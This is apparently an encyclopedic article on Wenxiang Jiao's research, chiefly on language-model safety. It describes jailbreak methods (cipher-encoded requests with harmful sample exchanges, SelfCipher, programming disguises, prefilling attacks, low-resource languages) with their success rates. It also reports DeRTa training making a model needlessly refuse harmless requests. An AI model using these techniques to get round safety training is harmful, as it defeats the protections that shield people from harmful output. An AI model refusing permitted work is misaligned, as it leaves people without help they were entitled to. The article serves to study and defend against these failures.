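# Wenxiang Jiao's research on cipher jailbreaks and the psychological profiling of language models

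## Who Wenxiang Jiao is and what his research covers

Wenxiang Jiao (焦文祥) is a researcher who works on large language models, programs such as GPT-4 that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. He is known mainly for two joint papers from 2023. In CipherChat, he and his co-authors found that when they wrote to GPT-4 in a cipher, it often gave harmful answers that it would normally withhold. For PsychoBench, he and a partly different group of co-authors gave language models thirteen psychological questionnaires and scored the answers much as a psychologist would score a person's.

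### Career and authorship

According to his old student profile, CUHK's *JIAO Wenxiang*, Jiao took a bachelor's degree in information engineering (2015) and a master's in optical engineering (2017) at Nanjing University before moving to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His doctoral work there, under Irwin King and Michael Lyu, dealt with machine translation and with recognising the speaker's emotion in each utterance of a conversation. He finished in 2021 and joined Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company, as a senior researcher. He worked first on translation, and in 2022 his team won a competition on translating African languages. His safety and psychology papers began in 2023.

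In 2025 Jiao moved to Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social app known in English as RedNote. As of June 2026, his home page groups his work under agents, reasoning, safety and personality. Much of his newest work concerns agents, such as DeepAgent, a system that searches more than 16,000 software tools for the ones a task needs.

In one sentence on the same page, Jiao says he studies "where large language models break" and turns the findings into benchmarks, agents and alignment methods. Otherwise, his views are known from the papers. The *News* log on his website lists several talks by title only, including "Scalable and Personalizable AI Agents" at the Agentic AI Summit 2026.

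Jiao wrote nearly all of these papers with others, and his role varies. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, while the corresponding author is responsible for the paper and has often supervised it. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Wenxiang Jiao*, lists him second, after Youliang Yuan, on both CipherChat and a later paper about training models to stop partway through an unsafe answer. He was the corresponding author of PsychoBench and of EmotionBench, a related study of emotional responses; Jen-tse Huang was first author of both. He was sixth of seven authors on XSafety, a test of model safety in ten languages, so the paper is hard to credit mainly to him. The *Publications* list on his own site names him as one of three equal first authors on a paper about debate between language models. The study he most clearly led is an early one on translation.

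### The ChatGPT translation study

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, compared it with the commercial services Google Translate, DeepL and Tencent's own TranSmart. They could reach ChatGPT only through its web page, which could not handle large batches, so they drew 50 sentences at random from each test set. They asked ChatGPT itself how to word the translation request, reduced its suggestions to three candidates and kept the one that scored best, though the three differed little.

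The main test covered all twelve directions between German, English, Romanian and Chinese. The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how far its words and phrases overlap with those of a human reference translation. In March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, the team reran six of the directions. These are the BLEU scores for those six and for English to Romanian, where ChatGPT did worst:

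| Direction | Google | DeepL | ChatGPT, December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 45.04 | 49.23 | 43.71 | 46.00 |
| English to German | 41.16 | 41.46 | 38.87 | 45.73 |
| Chinese to English | 31.66 | 31.22 | 24.73 | 28.50 |
| English to Chinese | 43.58 | 44.31 | 38.27 | 42.50 |
| German to Chinese | 38.71 | 40.46 | 34.46 | 38.16 |
| Romanian to Chinese | 39.05 | 38.95 | 30.84 | 37.84 |
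| English to Romanian | 46.03 | 48.39 | 24.85 | no test |

The first ChatGPT scored within about 6% of Google when translating between German and English. It scored 46% lower than Google from English to Romanian, but only about 10% lower from Romanian to English. Jiao and his coauthors guessed that ChatGPT had seen far less Romanian than English in training and so was much worse at writing it. ChatGPT also trailed on biomedical abstracts and Reddit comments, but it beat both Google and DeepL on transcribed speech.

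The team found one cheap remedy, which they called pivot prompting. They asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into English first and then, in the same answer, into the target language. This raised the Romanian-to-Chinese score from 27.51 to 34.19. (The starting point is lower than in the table because an update to ChatGPT in January 2023 had made its translations worse.)

GPT-4 then gained between 2 and 7 points in every direction tried, and it overtook Google in both directions between German and English. From Chinese to English it still trailed Google on BLEU, but human annotators preferred its translations. Three annotators ranked the translations without knowing which system had produced them, with ties allowed, and put GPT-4 first for 32 of the 50 sentences, Google for 20 and the older ChatGPT for 11. They also counted 7 mistranslations by GPT-4 and 16 by Google. BLEU penalises a good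 translation that uses different words from the reference, so the human ranking is probably the better guide, although it rests on 50 sentences in a single direction. The paper also cautions that the same query could give different results on different tries.

All of this is now out of date. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked best overall in the main annual translation competition, and that human reference translations reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A year later, *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reported average scores on general translation tests of 92 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 71 for Microsoft Translator.

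### Multi-agent debate

The debate paper, from May 2023, addressed a weakness in self-reflection, a popular technique that repeatedly asks a model to criticise and revise its own answer. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He, Jiao and colleagues (2023) observed that the revisions often change nothing. Once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They named this "degeneration of thought". To show it, they forced models through five rounds of either self-reflection or debate and counted by hand how often one round contradicted the one before. Such contradictions were rare under self-reflection.

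Their remedy uses three copies of a model. The first, the affirmative side, answers the question. The second, the negative side, is told to disagree, explain why, and give its own answer. The third, the judge, checks after each round whether the debate has reached a correct solution and ends it if so. If there is still no solution after three rounds, the judge must extract a final answer from the transcript.

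One of the test questions is to find Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3. The affirmative side took the mean and answered 2. The negative side objected that the speeds could not be averaged because the distance mattered, then calculated the answer for a hill of length *d*. The climb takes *d* seconds and the descent *d*/3, so Alice covers 2*d* metres in 4*d*/3 seconds, which is 1.5 metres per second. The judge ruled for the negative side.

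That question is one of 200 chosen because the intuitive answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 got 26% right by itself, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37% with debate. GPT-4 got 51% right by itself.

The other test used 1,000 Chinese sentences that are mistranslated if read literally. One of them, 吃掉敌人一个师, means "destroy a division of the enemy", but its verb is literally "eat up". GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 with self-reflection and GPT-4 all produced "Eat up an enemy division." With debate, GPT-3.5 produced "Eliminate an enemy division", after a first round in which the judge could not choose between the two. Professional translators scored the translations from 1 to 5. On the 200 sentences with an ambiguous word, GPT-3.5 scored 3.14 alone and 3.78 with debate, while GPT-4 scored 3.41. On the other 800, which had ambiguous grammar, GPT-3.5 with debate beat GPT-4 by only a few hundredths of a point. The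 paper's claim that debate makes GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4 at translation therefore depends heavily on the 200 sentences with an ambiguous word.

The answers got worse when the authors added a third and a fourth debater, and telling the two sides to disagree on every point worked less well than a milder instruction. The authors also suspected that the judge was biased. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's answer more often, by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 argued one side and by 120 to 77 when it argued the other. But GPT-4 was also the stronger translator, so bias may not explain all of those wins.

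On the trick questions, a debate generated 2.46 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer, and self-reflection generated 1.83 times as much. Perhaps any method would improve with that much extra computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that the early debate papers, including the one discussed here, did not compare methods using equal amounts of computation.

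*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with majority voting, using small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, giving nine answers in total, while the control took a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 6.6 on a broad knowledge test. It had no advantage over the majority vote, which did better by 2.3 points on a test of common sense. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. This fits an earlier finding by Liang and colleagues that translations got worse when they forced debates to continue.

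Later work has also found self-reflection more effective than the idea of degeneration of thought would suggest. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model that corrected itself for three rounds solved 61.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems using about 5,400 tokens (fragments of words), while debate solved 58.8% using about 18,200. The best evidence for debate comes from *RedDebate* (2025), in which three turns of debate made answers safer than self-critique did, even when self-critique was allowed the same amount of output.

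For questions with short answers that can be counted, voting looks more efficient than debate. The comparison is less clear for translation, because free text gives no majority to count. The nearest equivalent to voting in the 2023 paper, producing four translations and having an automatic scorer pick the best, scored 3.16 on the ambiguous words, well below debate's 3.78.

### Terms from psychology and AI safety

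PsychoBench uses psychological scales, which are standard questionnaires whose scored answers are meant to measure a trait, an attitude or a feeling. A typical item asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how talkative they are. Psychologists judge a scale by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats, reorders or rewords it. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure, which a researcher can show, for instance, by using the scores to predict behaviour. A scale can be reliable without being valid. If a language model rated itself as very talkative on every run and under every wording, but answered its users in single sentences, the scale would be reliable for that model but would not be a valid measure of how much it talks.

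Safety alignment is training meant to make a model decline harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safety alignment was meant to prevent.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, where what the model is able and inclined to do conflicts with its safety goals, as when a request is worded so that following it faithfully means breaking a safety rule. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety alignment does not cover. For example, a model might have learned Morse code from web pages but been trained to refuse only in plain English. This second explanation is the one relevant to CipherChat and XSafety.

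## Whether safety training carries over to ciphers and other languages

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, asked whether GPT-4 would still decline harmful requests written in a code it could read. They cite an earlier 2023 post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak about jailbreaking GPT-4 in Morse code. They developed CipherChat to test the question across many codes and kinds of harm.

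### The CipherChat test

A program encoded each question, sent it to the model and decoded the reply, so the question and answer never appeared in plain language. The prompt introduced the code and gave three encoded sample exchanges with harmful answers before the question. These samples helped the model use the code but also encouraged it to answer harmfully, which matters for interpreting the results.

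The questions came from a Chinese safety benchmark. The researchers removed those tied to China, kept 199 in each of 11 domains, and produced an English version with Google Translate and manual correction. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The codes included Morse, the Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet), and computer character codes such as ASCII and Unicode.

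GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unsafe. Human annotators also judged answers in one domain, crime, and GPT-4 agreed with them 96.3% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at 79.2%, for GPT-3.5's answers in English ASCII.

The average unsafe-answer rates include both practical help with crime and answers that were merely cruel or insulting. Many of the questions did not ask for anything dangerous. Some came from people who were unhappy, or annoyed with a piece of software, and the unsafe answer was a cruel or insulting reply. The rate came close to 100% in the domains of insult, unfairness and mental health, and was lower in privacy.

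With ASCII, the most effective of the English codes, the average unsafe-answer rate across all 11 domains was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for GPT-4. With Unicode, the most effective of the Chinese codes, the rates were 17.4% and 45.2%. Jiao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less safe because it understood the codes and followed the instructions better. They argued that safety training has to extend as far as a model's abilities do, and suggested including encoded text in it. Wei and colleagues call the failure of safety training to extend that far "mismatched generalization".

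### How far ability explains the failure

The published results are more detailed for the crime domain. An answer counts as intelligible if human annotators found it natural and relevant to the question. The unsafe-answer rate is a share of all answers, including the garbled ones. SelfCipher, in the last two rows, uses no real encoding. The conversation stays in plain English or Chinese, and the introduction tells the model to treat it as a cipher.

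| Code | GPT-3.5, intelligible | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, intelligible | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII (English) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar (English) | 0% | no result | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse (English) | 0% | no result | 86% | 55.3% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |
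| SelfCipher (English) | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |
| SelfCipher (Chinese) | 100% | 35.7% | 100% | 53.3% |

GPT-3.5 could not use Morse or the Caesar cipher at all, and it managed ASCII only about half the time. If all its unsafe answers were intelligible, then roughly three quarters of its intelligible ASCII answers were unsafe, against about two thirds of GPT-4's. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 was clearly less safe in the two Chinese codes, with unsafe rates of about 75% in UTF and 37% in Unicode, against 47% and 11% for GPT-4. The calculation is rough because it relies on intelligibility rates from only 50 answers per code, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 looked safer in real codes mainly because it so often failed to produce a usable answer. That supports the paper's explanation, but it is a weaker claim than "the more powerful the model, the less safe".

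SelfCipher is different because there was nothing to decode, so both models could read it. GPT-4 still gave far more unsafe answers, so understanding a code cannot be the reason. A better candidate is that GPT-4 follows instructions more closely, which the paper also mentions. That looks more like competing objectives, Wei and colleagues' other explanation for jailbreaks, than like mismatched generalization.

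The researchers then tested the parts of the SelfCipher prompt separately, again in the crime domain. GPT-4's unsafe-answer rate in English fell from 70.9% to 3.0% without the sample exchanges, and to 1.0% when the samples were harmless. It also fell to 1.0% when the harmful samples stayed but the prompt no longer mentioned a cipher. Neither the harmful samples nor the mention of a cipher had much effect alone. The researchers speculated that language models have a "secret cipher", partly because GPT-4 would answer strings of gibberish with similar strings. They also offered a simpler explanation, that an instruction to communicate in something other than natural language can bypass safety training done in natural language. The simpler explanation seems enough to account for these figures.

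Harmless samples made a large difference with real codes too:

| Code | GPT-4, unsafe with harmful samples | GPT-4, unsafe with harmless samples |
|---|---|---|
| Morse (English) | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar (English) | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| ASCII (English) | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 10.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-4 often gave unsafe answers in Morse and the Caesar cipher even without harmful examples to copy, which is good evidence of mismatched generalization. It hardly ever did so in ASCII, the code behind the headline figure of 72.1%. That figure therefore depends heavily on the harmful examples and is much weaker evidence about the effect of encoding alone.

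Results from other models also don't fit a simple link between ability and danger. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave intelligible answers in ASCII 96% of the time and no unsafe ones, though 6% of its SelfCipher answers were unsafe. Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could use neither of the two real codes it was tested on, but 70% of its SelfCipher answers were unsafe, compared with 2% for OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Evidently a model could read a code and still refuse in it, even in 2023, but the experiment doesn't show what Anthropic had done differently.

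Jiao and colleagues also tested new ciphers, made by scrambling the alphabet at random, and the models could not use them even after more than ten examples. The models seem to have relied on codes that appeared in their training data. This makes the problem somewhat smaller, since the number of codes in common use is limited, but Jiao and colleagues note that another team had succeeded with home-made ciphers that replace whole words.

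Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that their paper could help people produce harmful content. They published it in full because they believed open discussion of weaknesses was essential to making future systems robust. Jiao and his co-authors later used a cipher in PsychoBench.

### The 2024 retest

Most of the same team tested SelfCipher again in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which is mainly about decoupled refusal training, a way to teach models to refuse partway through an answer. The attack success rate was 6.5% for GPT-4 (GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024) and 81.0% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024). Both models were newer than those in the first study.

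The figures are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because the later tests used 200 different questions and five harmful samples instead of three, and people judged the answers by a stricter standard. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave specific information that someone could use to do harm, so an insult no longer counted. But both models faced the same conditions, and the more capable one was now much safer, the reverse of the 2023 result. GPT-4's vulnerability to SelfCipher was therefore not an unavoidable result of its greater ability.

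The improvement may have been narrow. The same GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 82.5% of the questions when they were disguised as a programming task. The contrast was even sharper for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which gave no harmful answers with SelfCipher but gave them to 80.5% of the questions with the programming disguise. Since SelfCipher encodes nothing, the retest does not show how the newer GPT-4 would have responded in Morse code or the Caesar cipher.

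### XSafety and the gap between languages

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether safety training carries over to ordinary languages other than English, as CipherChat had done for ciphers. These languages include Bengali and Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak. The paper's benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen of the issues came from the Chinese benchmark that CipherChat had used, and the last came from an English test of whether a model can recognise physically dangerous advice.

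The authors put the items through Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct the results twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second, and adapted sentences that would not have been harmful in the target culture. The authors then tested four models: ChatGPT (the June 2023 GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open model built on the first Llama. These are the unsafe-answer rates for some of the languages:

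| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| French | 13.7% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 17.4% | not supported | 56.6% |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 63.2% |
| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | not supported | 81.6% |
| Average of all non-English | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

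Every model was less safe in every other language than in English. ChatGPT had by far the best safety score in English, but its lead over PaLM 2 nearly disappeared in the other languages, and in Bengali PaLM 2 was safer.

Wang and colleagues observed that safety was generally worst in the languages with the least training data. OpenAI had not published the mix of languages in ChatGPT's data, so they used GPT-3's as a guide, which was 1.82% French, 0.03% Arabic and less than 0.01% Bengali. Bengali fits the pattern, but ChatGPT was safer in Arabic than in French.

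Some of the gap may be unrelated to safety alignment. ChatGPT did worst on the test of physically dangerous advice, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend on everyday knowledge. A model with poor Bengali could fail these because it misread the question or lacked the knowledge to identify a danger, and more refusal training would not help with either problem.

"All Languages Matter" also tested a simple remedy, an added instruction to think in English and then answer in the user's language, which resembles the pivot prompting in Jiao's translation study. ChatGPT's average unsafe-answer rate fell by 42%, from 16.8% to 9.7%. The reduction ranged from 78% in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) to 14% in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). The test covered only four languages and three of the 14 safety issues, and it left out Hindi and Bengali, where ChatGPT most needed improvement.

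The measurements are fairly crude. ChatGPT judged all answers except those to the multiple-choice questions, and it read answers in other languages only after Google had translated them into English. A bad translation could make a safe answer look unsafe or hide a harmful detail. People checked 1,400 of the verdicts and found 88.5% correct. The 11.5% error rate is large next to an unsafe-answer rate of 1.0%. GPT-4 was no better as a judge. In a sample of 100 cases where the two models disagreed, ChatGPT was right 76 times, mostly because GPT-4 had called safe answers unsafe.

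People also judged 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, in eight of the languages and on five of the safety issues. They found 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, slightly more than the automatic judge did, and between 5.8% and 10.6% of its answers in the other seven languages. For Hindi, they put the rate at 9.3%, compared with the automatic judge's 13.6%. The gap between English and the other languages was therefore real, but smaller than the automatic judge's results suggested. This check did not include Bengali or Arabic, so the 37.4% figure for Bengali comes only from the automatic judge.

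### Where things stand in 2026

OpenAI has since taken a different approach from the one Yuan and colleagues proposed. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how it trained o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI first taught o1 the text of its safety rules, using examples of reasoning that referred to them. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as scored by a second model that could consult the rules. OpenAI wanted o1 to work out what a request meant and check it against the rules, instead of reacting to how the request looked.

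The announcement opens with a user asking for help in evading the police. The request is written in a letter-shifting cipher much like Caesar's, and the user wants a reply in plain text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recognises that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. The same ability that Yuan and colleagues blamed for GPT-4's failures let o1 catch the trick. (Barak, who had posted about Morse code in 2023, co-wrote OpenAI's paper.) OpenAI also reported that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. The cipher example shows that a model can handle an encoded request safely, but OpenAI chose that one example itself, and the announcement gives no separate failure rate for such requests.

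There is better evidence on languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark published in July, tested 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. An automatic judge scored safety from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and over all four languages. The other 12 models scored only 0.03 lower on average over all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since the 0.53 includes the English prompts, its score on the other three languages alone must have been about 0.49.

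By this measure, the choice of model now matters far more than the choice of language. The English scores ranged from 0.20 for Mistral Large to 1.00, and three models, including GPT-4o, were slightly safer across the four languages than in English. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability in every setting, and the same caution seems right for a perfect score on a benchmark of four languages.

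Smaller models can still fail badly in languages with less training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from China, on harmful requests in eight languages. The attack success rate was 14% in Italian, 22% in Bengali and 95% in Swahili. Two standard kinds of safety training on XSafety's questions, none of which are in Swahili, left the Swahili rate unchanged. Scarce data cannot be the whole reason, because the rate was only 20% in Javanese, which the paper also classes as a low-resource language.

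XSafety has been influential both as a benchmark and as a source of training questions. *BabelSafe* (2026) credits it as the first multilingual safety benchmark. XSafety's items are mostly translated Chinese questions, with anything specific to China removed, so they test whether a model applies one standard of harm in ten languages. *BabelSafe* instead starts from the AI regulations of different regions, in their original languages, so it can test whether a model follows the rules that apply where its users live.

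## Training models to stop partway through an unsafe answer

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, the 2024 paper that retested SelfCipher, is mostly about a flaw in safety training data. A typical training example pairs a harmful request with an answer that refuses in its first words. The model gets no practice at refusing later, so it rarely stops once it has begun a harmful answer. The paper calls this refusal position bias. The bias matters most for disguised requests, which may look harmless until the model has started answering.

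Jiao and his co-authors recorded where Llama 3 8B Instruct refused in its answers to 800 test requests. It refused within the first five tokens in 478 answers, and later in only two of the other 322.

### Decoupled refusal training

The team's remedy, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), uses both a safe answer and a harmful answer to each harmful request. Like other training methods, it adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss has two terms:

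$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat{r}_{<k})\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{r}|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat{r}_{<t})\right]$$

In this formula, $q$ is the request, $r$ is the safe answer and $\hat{r}$ is the harmful answer, which is $|\hat{r}|$ tokens long. $\hat{r}_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before a random position $k$, and $\hat{r}_{<t}$ is the part before position $t$, where $t$ runs through the whole answer. $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the text left of the bar, given the text right of it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples. The negative logarithm of a probability falls as the probability rises, so training raises both probabilities.

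The first term trains the model to give the full safe answer after the request and a random-length opening of the harmful answer. The second trains it to produce "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful answer.

Suppose the harmful answer is "First mix A with B", counted as five tokens, and the safe answer is "Sorry, I can't help with that." If $k$ happens to be 3, the training targets are:

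| Harmful text so far | Target under the first term | Target under the second term |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | none | sorry |
| First | none | sorry |
| First mix | Sorry, I can't help with that. | sorry |
| First mix A | none | sorry |
| First mix A with | none | sorry |

The first term gives the model one transition from harm to refusal, and the second gives it five, one per token. A 300-token harmful answer would give it 300 transitions under the second term. The harmful words appear only to the right of the bar, as context, so the model is never trained to produce them.

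### Results and needless refusals

The team trained Llama 3 and Mistral models with 3,000 safety examples and tried six kinds of attack on them, including SelfCipher and the programming disguise from the retest. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Without DeRTa | With DeRTa |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B | 79.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 34.9% | 2.2% |

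The team also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, and found that the second term contributed most of the benefit. This makes sense because it supplies many more transitions, and it suggests that occasional examples of late refusals are not enough to teach a model to stop partway through an unsafe answer.

The training also made the model too cautious. In the team's test, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. After the team added 200 borderline examples to the training data, that rate fell to 18.0%, while the attack success rate rose to 13.2%. This is still far below any of the attack success rates without DeRTa, so the model kept most of its safety gain. But the headline figures come from the version trained without the borderline examples, so the corrected version is a better basis for comparing DeRTa with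 other defences.

The tests covered only conversations with one request and one answer, so they do not show what happens when a user leads the model towards harm over several messages. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues had described much the same fault a month before the DeRTa paper, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argued that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, and called this "shallow safety alignment".

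Starting an answer with a refusal prevented nearly all harmful answers, even in models with no safety training. The base versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced the answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone running an open model can do this, and at the time Anthropic offered prefilling as a feature of Claude. The safety-trained Llama 2 7B continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

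Qi and colleagues attribute the fault to how models learn. People who write training examples have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal follow almost automatically from the earlier ones, so the model learns little from them and training mostly changes the start of its response.

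The remedy in Qi's paper is almost the same as DeRTa's first term. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones to preserve its usefulness. The refusal came first half the time and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and 4.5% with 40. The gain was smaller against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Its success rate on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

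Qi's method has no counterpart to DeRTa's second term. The DeRTa ablation suggests that this omission weakens the method, but the two papers used different models and attacks, so their figures don't show which method is better. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, called deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

### Later tests and alternatives

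In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with Qi's kind of training on much longer harmful openings. After 500 tokens, these models refused only about 40% of the time, possibly because Qi's own examples had stopped at 100 tokens. Models without this training hardly refused at all. DeRTa trains on the whole length of the harmful answer and might hold up better, but they did not test it.

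They also found that the protection was easy to lose. After 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, a Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. This is a serious weakness for open models, which developers routinely fine-tune.

Their alternative leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At intervals during an answer, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at that point. With this check, refusal rates stayed near 100% even 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer, and the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models' internal states evidently still indicated that the text was harmful while the models continued it. The check works only where the operator controls the system, because a user running an open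 model can switch it off.

Other researchers have kept the training approach and changed the lessons. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages. Between 20 and 100 tokens into an unsafe answer, its models gave each unsafe token a probability about 8,000 times lower than the unaligned model did, compared with about 27 times lower for the baseline. (These are conversions of the paper's average logarithms, 9.0 and 3.3.)

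*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer needless refusals than models trained on refusal phrases or on both, across training sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. DeRTa trains models to produce a single apologetic word at every position, which may partly explain its rise in needless refusals. *FalseReject* (2025) trained models to reason through requests that only seem dangerous, and reports that this also deepened their alignment. Needless refusals and deeper alignment seem less closely linked than the first DeRTa results suggested.

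A model could also repair an answer instead of abandoning it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) teaches a model to issue a command to go back a certain number of tokens, drop the unsafe passage and continue. This seems better suited to a long answer with one unsafe paragraph, because a refusal would discard the safe text too.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead uses shallowness. Its models assess the conversation and write down a decision to refuse or comply before they reply. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made even an unaligned model perfectly safe, much as the forced apology had in Qi's experiment. But when the researchers forced "comply", the models with safety training still gave far safer replies than those without it, so the training had changed the replies as well as the decision.

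None of these methods is clearly the best. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three training objectives on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. No objective achieved all three of the desired properties: refusal spread widely through the network, safety that was separable from the model's other abilities, and behaviour that was easy to correct in detail.

### Warning of dangers nobody asked about

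All of these defences concern a user who asks for something harmful. PaSBench, a 2025 benchmark, instead tests whether a model will warn someone about a danger without being asked. In *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who forgets to turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen and so doesn't know there is anything to ask.

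The researchers collected 288 pieces of safety knowledge, mainly from Chinese safety books and government websites. They used AI models to turn these into 416 scenarios, which people then checked. Of the scenarios, 288 are written logs of a person's activities and 128 are sequences of one to four images. Each one ends before the accident, while a warning could still help. The model has instructions to act as a reminder assistant, but no user asks it anything.

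The team tested 36 models, running each scenario 16 times. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model had identified the right risk, and agreed with a manual check 94.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, succeeded in 71% of its attempts on images and 64% on text. It got all 16 attempts right for only 55% of the image scenarios and 45% of the text ones. This second measure is demanding because a single miss counts as failure, but a safety monitor should be dependable.

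Yuan and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because their reasoning about what they observe is unstable, and less because they lack knowledge. When asked whether the underlying safety statements were true, every model shown scored above 80%. The researchers then returned to scenarios that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had failed, supplied the relevant safety rule, and asked whether anything in the scene broke it. The models now found the danger in 68% to 93% of cases. Repeated attempts also helped GPT-4.1 nano, which was right only about 30% of the time on a single attempt at the image scenarios but found 87.5% of the risks at least once over 32 attempts.

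The evidence is good but not conclusive. Every statement in the knowledge test was true, which favours a model inclined to agree, although the model also had to explain its answers. Supplying the rule removes the need to remember it, so the second test cannot distinguish poor reasoning from poor recall. The paper's discussion of the main results points to poor recall, partly because the reasoning model o1 did notably worse than some models that do not reason at length. Both explanations are consistent with a model that has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it unprompted.

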